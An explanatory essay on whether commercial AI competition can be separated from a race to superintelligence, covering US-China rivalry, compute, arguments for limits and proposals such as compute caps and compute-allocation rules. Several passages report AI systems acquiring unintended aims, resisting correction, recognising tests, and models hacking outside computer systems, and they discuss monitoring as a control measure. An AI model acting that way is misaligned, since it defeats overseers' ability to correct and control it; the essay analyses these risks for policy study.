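# Commercial AI competition and superintelligence risk: can the two races be separated?

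## What are the two races, and what would it mean to separate them?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete to build and sell more capable systems, and the governments of the United States and China each want their own companies to lead. Many people inside those companies also expect this work to eventually produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. They warn that its makers might be unable to control it, with catastrophic results for everyone, including whoever builds it first. One proposal is for a nation to keep competing commercially while it negotiates limits on superintelligence with its rivals.

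That proposal distinguishes two races that have so far looked much like one. Companies compete for customers and revenue in the commercial race, and for superintelligence and the power that would come with it in the other. The same companies are in both races, use the same staff and machines for both, and sometimes describe both to the same audience. Anthropic's stock market prospectus, which leaked in September 2026, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

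### Frontier developers and compute

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led the field. Their competitors included Meta and xAI in the United States and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China. A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question or a file of code, into an output. To set the weights, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text throughout an enormous collection, adjusting the weights slightly after each error. The developer then has the model attempt tasks and reinforces whatever works. Nobody writes the resulting abilities by hand, so the developer has to test the model to find out what they are.

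All of this takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. A training run uses a great deal in one stretch. Serving customers uses more with every question, and the amount affects the quality of the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 on its Intelligence Index at the lowest effort setting and 58 at the highest, with the same weights. The highest setting cost ten times as much per task. A developer with spare chips can therefore get a better product, or a better research assistant for its own staff, from a model it already has.

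The two races are connected in practice because they use the same chips, which are largely interchangeable between uses. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 50,000 to serve customers, 45,000 for capability research (the work and compute that go into making models more capable) and 5,000 for safety research. To double the safety share, it must take 5,000 chips away from paying customers or from the next model. Every frontier developer has to make some such division. Income from customers also pays for more chips, which are used to train the next model, which brings in more customers.

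Safety effort is broader than safety research. It covers the staff, compute and time that a company uses to make its models less likely to cause harm, and the revenue it gives up in doing so. Researchers have to run a model many thousands of times to see how it misbehaves, and often run a second model to monitor the first. A finished model also earns nothing during an extra month of testing. However, safety effort overlaps with capability research, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both less likely to do damage and much easier to sell.

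### Superintelligence and the loss of control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its usual meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the industry still uses it in roughly that way. Nobody has announced such a system. The models on sale in late 2026 are very strong in some kinds of work and weak in others. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six of them tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

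The fear of losing control starts with training, which rewards behaviour that scores well. A model may therefore acquire an aim that differs from the intended one but looks the same in tests. A system can pursue almost any aim more easily if it stays switched on and has money, computers and access to other systems. A capable enough system would then have reason to resist correction, even though nobody designed it to preserve itself. People can catch and retrain a misbehaving model today, but they might fail with one that recognises their tests and plans better than they do.

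A sceptic could reply that training might reliably instil the intended aims, or that weaker AI systems might be able to supervise stronger ones. But nobody has demonstrated either for superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's work on alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend), acknowledged in September 2026 that there was not yet a plan for solving it at that level. OpenAI's models hacked into outside computer systems in 2026, which is evidence that developers' controls can fail even on much weaker models, though not evidence about what a superintelligence would want. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would bring a different danger, because whoever commanded it could hold on to power without anyone else's support.

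Speed makes all of this harder. In recursive self-improvement, an AI does the research that produces a more capable AI, which then does the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on 5 November 2026 that models inside Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as in late 2025, mostly because AI agents were helping with the research. Anthropic kept much of the underlying detail secret, so outsiders cannot check the finding. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the company did so because the detail was commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, doubts that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

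### "Super Intelligence" as a government term

Since the autumn of 2026, "superintelligence" has had a second, official meaning in the United States. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The name was chosen after a poll on the president's social media account, where it won 65% of more than 50,000 votes against "superior intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

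The order covers ordinary AI. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, explains that the order uses the existing federal definition of AI as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A spam filter fits that definition. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their old wording, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a new legal definition to go with the new name.

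The president had adopted an existing term of art, according to Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and politicians were using it in its older sense that same month. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described as a ban on one type of AI. Under the order's definition, the same wording would also ban spam filters. Dickey, a lawyer writing for privacy professionals in *AI by any other name?* (2026), expects organisations to have to manage two vocabularies for what may be the same systems. Some politicians have rejected the new vocabulary. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence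 in the older sense, as Giella reported.

As a result, a document's title no longer shows whether it is about superintelligence. On the day of the order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) lists what each company is expected to have: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. These safeguards are for the AI that companies build now and next, and none of them limits how capable a model may become. Any text on "Super Intelligence" that comes out of the talks between Washington and Beijing should likewise be read clause by clause before anyone counts it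 as a limit on superintelligence.

From here on, superintelligence as one word has the older meaning, and "Super Intelligence" in quotation marks is the government's name for AI in general.

### The two rivalries

Both races run through two rivalries, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China.

Leads among the companies are short. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while Google's best model had 50. Three weeks later, newer models had overtaken it. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than its predecessor,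 which puts it at about 62. Google had reached 60 with Gemini 4 Carbon.

Who leads also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from the fields where they expect advanced AI to be worth most, but found it poor at software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that one generation earlier, OpenAI's model led Anthropic's by 166 to 164 overall on Epoch AI's index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The two indices measure different things on different scales, but neither shows any company with a secure overall lead.

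Prices fall quickly as well. In late October, GPT-6 Astra was one point below the top score on the index. By mid-November, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Sol, which had the same score, at about 15% of the cost per task. A developer that kept selling the same model at the same price for a few months would be charging frontier prices for performance available from its competitors, or from its own next model, for a fraction of the money.

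The gap between the two countries is wider and harder to measure. The usual comparison relies on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the strongest of them are Chinese. In October the best was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were still to be released. It scored 46 points, 12 behind the American leader. The gap was only 3 points in the previous version of the index, but Artificial Analysis had since changed the tests and moved most of the scoring weight to private questions, so the increase does not mean that China fell nine points further behind. The gap also varies by test. Kimi scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but it beat every American model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another of the nine tests.

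Governments have more at stake in AI than sales. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Competition between companies also affects this national rivalry. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic warned that the copied abilities could end up in military and surveillance systems without the original safeguards. If that is right, selling access to a frontier model helps a strategic competitor as well as the customer.

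### Three senses of "separate"

People who say the races can be separated may be making different claims, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

Separation by technology would mean that a company can sell advanced AI without building superintelligence. Its products would be tools that are useful enough to sell but limited so that people stay in control of them, and they could keep improving without bringing superintelligence closer. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, already does the reverse. It pursues only superintelligence, and investors valued it at $30 billion in early 2025 although it had no product. It is less clear whether companies can develop commercial AI without pursuing superintelligence, because the eleven fields that Kan and colleagues chose for their commercial value include recursive self-improvement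 as well as finance, law and chip design.

Separation by diplomacy would mean that countries can compete in trade and still agree on limits. Rivalry alone does not rule this out, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear arms treaties while opposing each other almost everywhere else. But the makers of nuclear warheads never depended on sales to the public. The US government was also unenthusiastic about new international bodies in the autumn of 2026. According to Wiley, Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid creating governance structures that could constrain innovation.

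Separation by effort would mean that companies can compete on capability without cutting the chips, people and time they give to safety. It could succeed even if the other two kinds of separation fail. It could also succeed without preventing superintelligence, since a company might devote a lot to safety and still build one. OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 shows the pull of both safety and competition. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while Basu noted reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

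The three senses do depend on one another in one respect. Two governments could agree on a crude limit, such as a cap on the compute that goes into any one model, without a clear technical line between commercial products and superintelligence. But the cap would hold back the best commercial products along with superintelligence, so each government would be asking its own companies to give up sales.

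## What is the argument for competing on products while limiting superintelligence?

A limit on superintelligence that also held back the best commercial models would cost each country sales. People who want such a limit reply that a country could keep most of the value of AI without going near superintelligence, and that the part it gave up was never worth having. Their argument has four steps:

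1. Most of the economic and military value of AI comes from controllable tools, which people stay in charge of.
2. A superintelligence that nobody can control is no prize for whoever builds it first.
3. If one did escape control, it would harm both rivals and not just its builder.
4. Each side can therefore limit superintelligence out of self-interest and still compete on everything else.

### Who makes the argument, and how far they take it

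Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made the case in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, which criticized a strategy that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the "entente". Under it, democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from their adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. They would also offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for supporting their coalition. Tegmark objected that China would respond in kind and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. He called this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold than superintelligence. AGI means AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people.

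Tegmark proposes that each country develop controllable AI tools as fast as it can and write national safety standards for them, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. A company that wanted to sell AGI would have to show quantitatively that it could control the system, as makers of jet engines must show a failure rate below one in a million per hour. Nobody can do that for AGI yet, so it would stay off the market. For the most dangerous systems, the standards would cover development as well as sale. The United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and only later press other countries to follow.

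Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, and the institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that companies talk about productivity and profit but mainly want a system that can replace workers one for one. States talk about scientific and economic leadership, while their security officials fear that the first country to build AGI could gain an insurmountable advantage. He thinks both companies and states believe that intelligence is power, and that each expects to hold that power. In his view they are all wrong to expect this, because no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence. He proposes definitions and compute caps to put a limit into practice.

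Gina Raimondo, who oversaw controls on chip exports to China as President Biden's commerce secretary, asks for less than a limit on superintelligence. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026), she argues that the United States needs to outcompete China on the technology while working with it on the risks. She had explained her reasons two months earlier on the podcast One Decision, in *US-China AI Race (ft Gina Raimondo), Kyiv Shakeup, Kash to Moscow* (2026). Experts on cyberattacks and bioterrorism had told her that the only real protection is to have the more capable technology, so she thinks the United States has to be "in it to win it". She also wants other countries to run on American AI before they come to depend on China's. But neither government gains if terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon, so she wants the two to write rules for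 such dangers quickly. She likens the task to nuclear détente.

Raimondo's first reason is an argument against any limit on superintelligence, since a country that can protect itself only by having more capable AI has no obvious point at which to stop developing it. In New Delhi on 13 October 2026, she said she was not asking for AI to slow down, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *曾主掌对华芯片管制的美前商务部长，喊话AI全球合作*, 2026).

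Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND divide the rivalry between the United States and China into five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. The two countries compete to invent the most capable AI, to use it in their armed forces and intelligence services, to spread it through their economies, and to supply the chips, data centres and standards that the rest of the world builds on. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both should avoid. Kahl and Mitre think the United States may have a narrow lead in the first race but is much weaker in the others. For example, China installs the most industrial robots of any country, and it offers subsidised AI infrastructure to developing countries that American investors neglect.

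They propose narrow cooperation with China to address the fifth race, starting with sharing information about accidents and safety methods. But the goal of their first race is AGI, and they want the US government to make sure that American companies have the computing power, data, talent and energy to win it.

The US government's position in November 2026 was close to Raimondo's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models while they competed for supremacy, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Daniel Castro argues in ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) that this kind of technical cooperation does not require the two countries to align their laws.

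Of these people, only Tegmark and Aguirre want to stop anyone from building uncontrollable AI. The others would leave both countries free to build superintelligence and would try to make the attempt safer. Many people agree that rivals can compete and cooperate at once, but far fewer have endorsed the fourth step.

### Is most of the value in controllable tools?

Tegmark supports the first step with a list of uses. AI research had just won a Nobel Prize for its potential to transform medicine, and he expected controllable tools to cut road deaths, customise education, speed up work on clean energy and make most goods more cheaply. He thought AGI would add too little to justify the risk, and that people could wait decades for it.

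Competition between the two countries also depends on much more than who has the most capable model. Kahl wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that by January 2026 the best American and Chinese models were already about equally useful for drafting, translation, routine code and customer service. In such work, a supplier wins on price and on how many people use the product. Raimondo believes that China is far ahead in adoption, partly because Americans fear for their jobs. Chan said in congressional testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI.

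However, Aguirre's account of why companies race is a serious problem for the first step. Wages make up a substantial share of the roughly $100 trillion world economy, so replacing even a fraction of workers would bring in trillions of dollars a year. He adds that AI companies expect a customer to pay thousands of dollars a year to replace an employee, but not for a tool that makes the employee more productive. If he is right, Tegmark's standards would keep the most valuable product off the market.

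How much commercial opportunity remains depends heavily on where the limit is set. A ban on uncontrolled AGI could rule out the automated worker, and with it much of the money companies hope to earn. A limit only on superintelligence would still allow systems that do a person's job about as well as the person does, provided that people could control them.

Tegmark's examples from 2024 are also mostly specialised systems, whereas frontier companies now compete on general models. When a critic questioned whether tools can be safe, Tegmark answered that he had defined them as controllable, so a system without a guarantee of control would not qualify. By that definition, every valuable product that people manage to control counts as a tool, so the first step may be true only by definition. It is a factual claim only if there is a separate test of which products people can control.

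The argument has more support on military value, some of it from an opponent. Tegmark points out that today's military AI consists of controllable tools, because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons. Amodei, arguing in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, used AI-driven drones as his example of how China could dominate democracies. Drones do not require superintelligence, so his example suggests that much of the military value is in tools. It also suggests that limiting superintelligence would not remove the danger he fears.

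Superintelligence might be able to neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent, for instance through superhuman cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. Ordinary tools might not be able to do this, and a state that could do it safely would gain more than any number of better drones could give it. The second step of the argument considers whether a state could do it safely.

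### Would the winner get a prize?

The second step, read literally, is hard to deny, because a machine that nobody controls does not serve its builder. People disagree about whether the first superintelligence will be uncontrolled. Tegmark thinks it will be, because he believes companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

Amodei and others in the industry agree that smarter-than-human machines could take over, but expect to keep control of theirs. Critics of Tegmark's essay mentioned several possible ways to do this. Developers could train a model on human values before it is capable enough to deceive them. They could also run it inside a larger program that reads its notes, checks any code it tries to run and blocks anything suspicious. One critic who favoured such monitoring expected it to contain an AGI but not a superintelligence.

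Tegmark challenged the companies to publish a workable plan for controlling superintelligence. He argued that a company with a secret plan would have every reason to share it, because if a rival won the race, the company would be better off if the rival's AI were under control than if it had taken over. Two years later, the head of alignment at Anthropic still acknowledged that there was no plan for superintelligence, and OpenAI's models had broken into outside computer systems. This supports Tegmark on timing, but it does not show that the problem is unsolvable.

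The two sides also disagree about how much proof of safety to require. Tegmark wants numerical evidence of the kind regulators demand for nuclear reactors. His critics reply that language models, unlike reactors, do not have parts with known tolerances, so this standard might rule out products already on sale. They would settle for several layers of imperfect safeguards. A government that accepted the critics' standard might decide that it could control a superintelligence, and would then see a real benefit in winning the race to build one.

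If control is possible, the next question is how long the winner's advantage would last. Trump stated a strong view in July 2026: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes this as an example of zero-sum rhetoric that Greminger finds concerning. Amodei fears, more specifically, that Chinese projects will risk losing control of their AI and, if they keep control, will be able to dominate democracies militarily.

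In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, questions how much a Chinese lead in AI would matter. He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals, energy, trained soldiers and supply lines before it can use AI drones in a war, and its lead may disappear when a rival releases its next model. He also finds Amodei's essay contradictory, because Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but, when discussing China, assumes that the same systems will obey their governments.

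Kahl likewise expects no single winner. He thinks the United States might lead in the most advanced models and services while China leads in cheap models and in putting AI into machines and factories. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, rejects the idea that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and sees no clear end point to the race.

These replies are strong when the lead is a few months in models like today's. They are weaker when recursive self-improvement is possible, because it might quickly turn a small lead into a large one. Wang's view also makes Tegmark's argument somewhat less urgent. If power plants and factories limit what any AI can do, the winner gains less, but an AI that escaped control might also do less damage.

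Pursuing a lasting advantage could be dangerous even if one were achievable. If Chinese planners believed that the United States was about to build superintelligence, they would have to choose between permanent subordination and trying to stop it. AI Frontiers suggests that they might attack data centres and chip factories with limited strikes or cyberattacks. Bauschard cites a similar warning that China might move against Taiwan before an American lead became permanent. In both cases, the United States would suffer some of the harm from pursuing its lead before it had secured it. But the threat of such attacks would deter the United States only if China could see how close it was to superintelligence and could do enough damage to stop it.

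### Would a failure harm both rivals?

People who disagree about the rest of this argument often accept its third step, that the danger is shared. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a House committee in June 2025 that the world could face an existential crisis if any nation built superintelligence in current conditions. His examples were the destruction of electrical grids, incurable viruses and the emptying of every bank account in the world (Beall, 2025). He still wanted the United States to protect its AI from China and promote it abroad, so believing that the danger is shared does not by itself lead someone to favour a limit.

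China's leaders may also see AI as a danger to themselves. According to Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin argued in September 2026 that AI threatened Communist Party rule and called for more control. His concern is more about political stability than superintelligence, but it could still lead to domestic limits.

A smaller failure, such as a model breaking into its own developer's systems or causing blackouts in one country, might not harm a rival and could even help it. The third step holds for a superintelligence that escapes everyone's control, but it becomes less reliable as failures become less like that case.

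### Is self-interest enough?

Tegmark believes that each government would ban uncontrollable AI at home even without a treaty, because no government wants a domestic company to build something that could overthrow it. Countries likewise adopted drug and aircraft standards in their own interest. He thinks leaders have not yet acted because they don't understand the danger, which he blames on a well-funded campaign to convince them that a way to control such AI will be found in time.

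However, the analogy with drugs fails at the third step, because a country that bans an unsafe drug protects its own patients whatever its neighbours do, while a country that bans superintelligence is still exposed to one built abroad. Each side therefore has a self-interested reason to want both sides limited, but a weaker reason to limit itself alone. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

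Critics of *The Hopium Wars* added that a government could apply strict standards to consumer products while secretly building AGI for its military. Leaders might also risk losing control if they thought the other side would otherwise win. Tegmark's version avoids these problems only if both governments are nearly certain that the first superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), Elliot Leavy argues that restraint would let China win the AI race. He was responding to Amodei's essay of September 2026, which called for slower development, independent evaluators inside AI companies and checkpoints before each release. Leavy says a country can win by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks a slowdown would make both harder for the United States. China is already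 ahead in open-weight models, he says, and people downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months.

Half of Leavy's objection depends on rejecting the second step, because his second route leads to victory only if the superintelligence obeys its builder. His point about open-weight models does not require rejecting that step. Once strangers have copied a model's weights, they can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Any limit that relied on withdrawing dangerous models would therefore stop American companies from publishing their strongest ones, and they would lose a market in which China already leads. A limit set far above the capability of today's models would avoid that loss.

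Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed who sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, gives the most direct reply to the "gift to China" objection. He cites an estimate by Epoch AI that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. They also advance largely by distilling stronger American models, so he expects them to slow down if American companies do. But distillation only helps a company that is behind. A Chinese company that had caught up could continue with its own research, though with far fewer chips. Hyams's reply therefore supports a slowdown about as long as the American lead. According to Bauschard, Amodei sets the same limit and would have democracies slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects.

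Some Chinese officials suspect the reverse, that "AI safety" is another name for holding China back, according to a column republished by Jewish World Review. At most one of these suspicions can be right about any particular limit, but each government can hold its own, and that would be enough to prevent an agreement.

### What safety rules would cost the American lead

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate how much AI safety laws would cost companies. He considered laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report serious problems to the government. From the budgets of two non-profit testing groups, he guessed that a large company might spend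 $25 million on the tests. He expected the next flagship model to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the training cost.

People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would bring the true cost closer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. He estimated that the United States had ten times China's compute, which gave it a lead of one to two years. A 2% increase in costs would reduce the ratio from 10 to about 9.8. If each tenfold increase in compute is worth the same amount of time, the United States would lose three to six days of that lead.

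The administration's decisions about chip exports could matter far more. Alexander cited projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington approved a sale of advanced chips that it was then considering, the ratio would fall to about 2. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. The projection was not for that decision, so the ratio of 2 may not apply. Even so, by allowing the sales, the government showed that it will give up part of its lead over China for revenue.

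Alexander's estimate is an answer to people who oppose testing and disclosure because of China, but it does not show that a limit on superintelligence would also sacrifice little of America's advantage. If American companies could not train models larger than China's largest, they would lose the entire tenfold advantage rather than 2% of it. Alexander recognises the difference, and notes that most people who discuss a pause want one that binds China too.

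### Which premises are empirical?

The first step is mostly factual. Once there is an agreed test of which systems people can control, sales figures can show how much customers pay for AI that assists workers and how much for AI that replaces them. The third step is also factual and is the least disputed, although nobody can test it safely.

The second step combines a factual question with a judgment about risk. Researchers may find out whether a method of control works on increasingly strong models. Governments would still have to judge whether a 1% or a 10% chance of losing control is acceptable, and whether developers should have to prove safety before they proceed, because experiments can't settle either question.

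The fourth step depends on a prediction about how the other government will behave and on a judgment about values. Two officials could agree that an American race to superintelligence had a one in ten chance of ending in loss of control, and still disagree about whether to race. An official who thought permanent rule by the Chinese Communist Party would be nearly as bad as human extinction might accept those odds if China seemed certain to race, while one who thought life under a rival was far better than no life would refuse. In response to the first official, Tegmark argues that an uncontrollable machine would not protect anyone from dictatorship either, and that controllable tools would let both countries keep deterring each other.

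## Where could a line be drawn between commercial AI and superintelligence?

Even if both governments accepted the whole argument, they would still need a rule defining which systems the limit covers. The rule would have to apply before anyone finished building superintelligence, and inspectors would have to be able to apply it to a company that wanted to keep going. The main proposals base the limit on the kind of system, how much compute it takes, what a company uses its compute for, or how fast AI improves AI. All of them would leave a large AI industry in place.

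### By kind of system

Aguirre breaks AGI down into autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre thinks the combination of all three would let a machine replace a person outright, and would also make it very hard to control.

A company could sell any system that clearly lacks high capability, generality or autonomy. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but does nothing else. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a personal assistant could be both general and autonomous if it were not very capable. A highly capable general model would be acceptable if it could answer questions but not act. If a system acts by itself, Aguirre, like Tegmark, wants numerical evidence that people can control it.

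For systems that combine all the properties, Aguirre would make developers strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if no one proved fault. In some cases executives would face criminal charges. Regulators would license the most capable systems and require numerical safety guarantees before development began. Aguirre expects most companies to give up on full AGI under these conditions. He would prohibit superintelligence outright by capping compute.

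The weakness of this line is that its properties are hard to measure. Aguirre gives no scale for any of them and concedes that precise definitions are harder here than for superintelligence. Autonomy is especially hard to measure because it depends partly on the software around a model. A customer can take a model that only answers questions and write a short program that carries out each answer and prompts the model for the next step. This makes the system autonomous without changing the model's weights.

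Aguirre notes that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others. He suggests training models to be poor at planning or to avoid questions about what to do, either of which would make a worse product. When he wrote in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other properties, but by late 2026 frontier developers were selling general models as agents that carry out long software tasks by themselves. A strict version of this line would now take existing products off the market, and a loose one would depend on a regulator's judgment of how much autonomy to allow.

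### By compute

Aguirre uses compute to rule out superintelligence because inspectors can count it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. He proposes two caps:

- No output of an AI model may draw on more than 10^27 FLOP in total, including the training.
- No AI system may run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second.

A system running at the maximum speed would reach the limit on total computation in 10^7 seconds, or about four months. Developers would also have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP per second. Aguirre equates the reporting threshold for speed with roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the cap on speed equals roughly 100,000 of them.

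The appendixes to *Keep The Future Human* start the count with every computation whose result could have changed the output, so a company could not escape the cap by training an enormous model and then using its answers to train a small one.

When Aguirre proposed the caps, nobody had used as much as 10^27 FLOP to train a model, so every product then on sale would have been legal. Specialised systems need far less compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size could produce 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth if companies kept refining them.

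A fixed cap on compute becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models followed the same trend, a system that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need about 10^25 in five years, which is only the threshold for reporting. The price of hardware with the same performance also falls by about 30% a year. Together, the two trends would cut costs by a factor of almost 600 in five years, so a $1 billion training run would cost less than $2 million. Far more companies could then afford to build the system, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller groups of chips.

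Governments could lower the cap to compensate, and Aguirre expects they might have to. But each reduction would outlaw models that companies trained legally under the old cap, unless governments exempted them. He also acknowledges that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. The caps would therefore be a stopgap, and he thinks regulators might eventually have to measure capability directly.

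Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a narrower rule. It would restrict a training run only if the run exceeded a compute threshold and was meant to produce AI that could automate AI research, chip design or the creation of something catastrophic, such as an engineered pathogen. A large weather-forecasting model would therefore be exempt. But inspectors would have to judge a model's purpose as well as its size, and a developer could describe a model capable of automating AI research as a coding tool for its customers.

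### By what the compute is used for

A government could instead regulate how companies use their chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that each frontier developer use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave no more than 5% for capability research. Companies could sell as much as they liked. Auditors with the same access as employees would check these percentages, and companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with a few exceptions. The auditors would not need to decide whether each experiment was really about safety, because a company that used its safety compute to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors.

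Under a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), companies would continue as they are until automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk. Policy would then encourage them to move compute and staff from the risky research to serving customers, developing new applications or improving safety.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models what customers would lose from such a shift. In the model, a company gives 45% of its compute to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety. The model runs from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed. The company's total compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for research, so halving the research share cuts the speed at any given moment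 to about 71% of what it would otherwise be.

Suppose the company halves its research share to 25% and gives the freed chips to customers, who now have 70%. The number of months it takes to finish, T, follows from:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/25) × (2^(18/12) − 1) ≈ 3.59, so T ≈ 22.1

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the research the company would have done in 18 months at full speed. At the lower share, the company needs √2 times as much accumulated research capacity to get equally far. The delay is only 4.1 months because the company's stock of chips keeps growing. Without that growth, the delay would be 7.5 months.

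Gan values what customers receive as the square root of model quality multiplied by the compute that serves them. Quality rises tenfold by the end, when the company no longer needs capability research and so uses 95% of its compute to serve customers. The table applies these equations to the example but omits Gan's small discount for later services.

| Month | Customers' share at full speed | Customers' share with research halved | Effect of the cut on services |
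|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 70% | 25% more |
| 6 | 45% | 70% | 20% more |
| 12 | 45% | 70% | 10% more |
| 15 | 45% | 70% | 2% less |
| 18 | 95% | 70% | 55% less |
| 22.1 | 95% | 95% | No difference |

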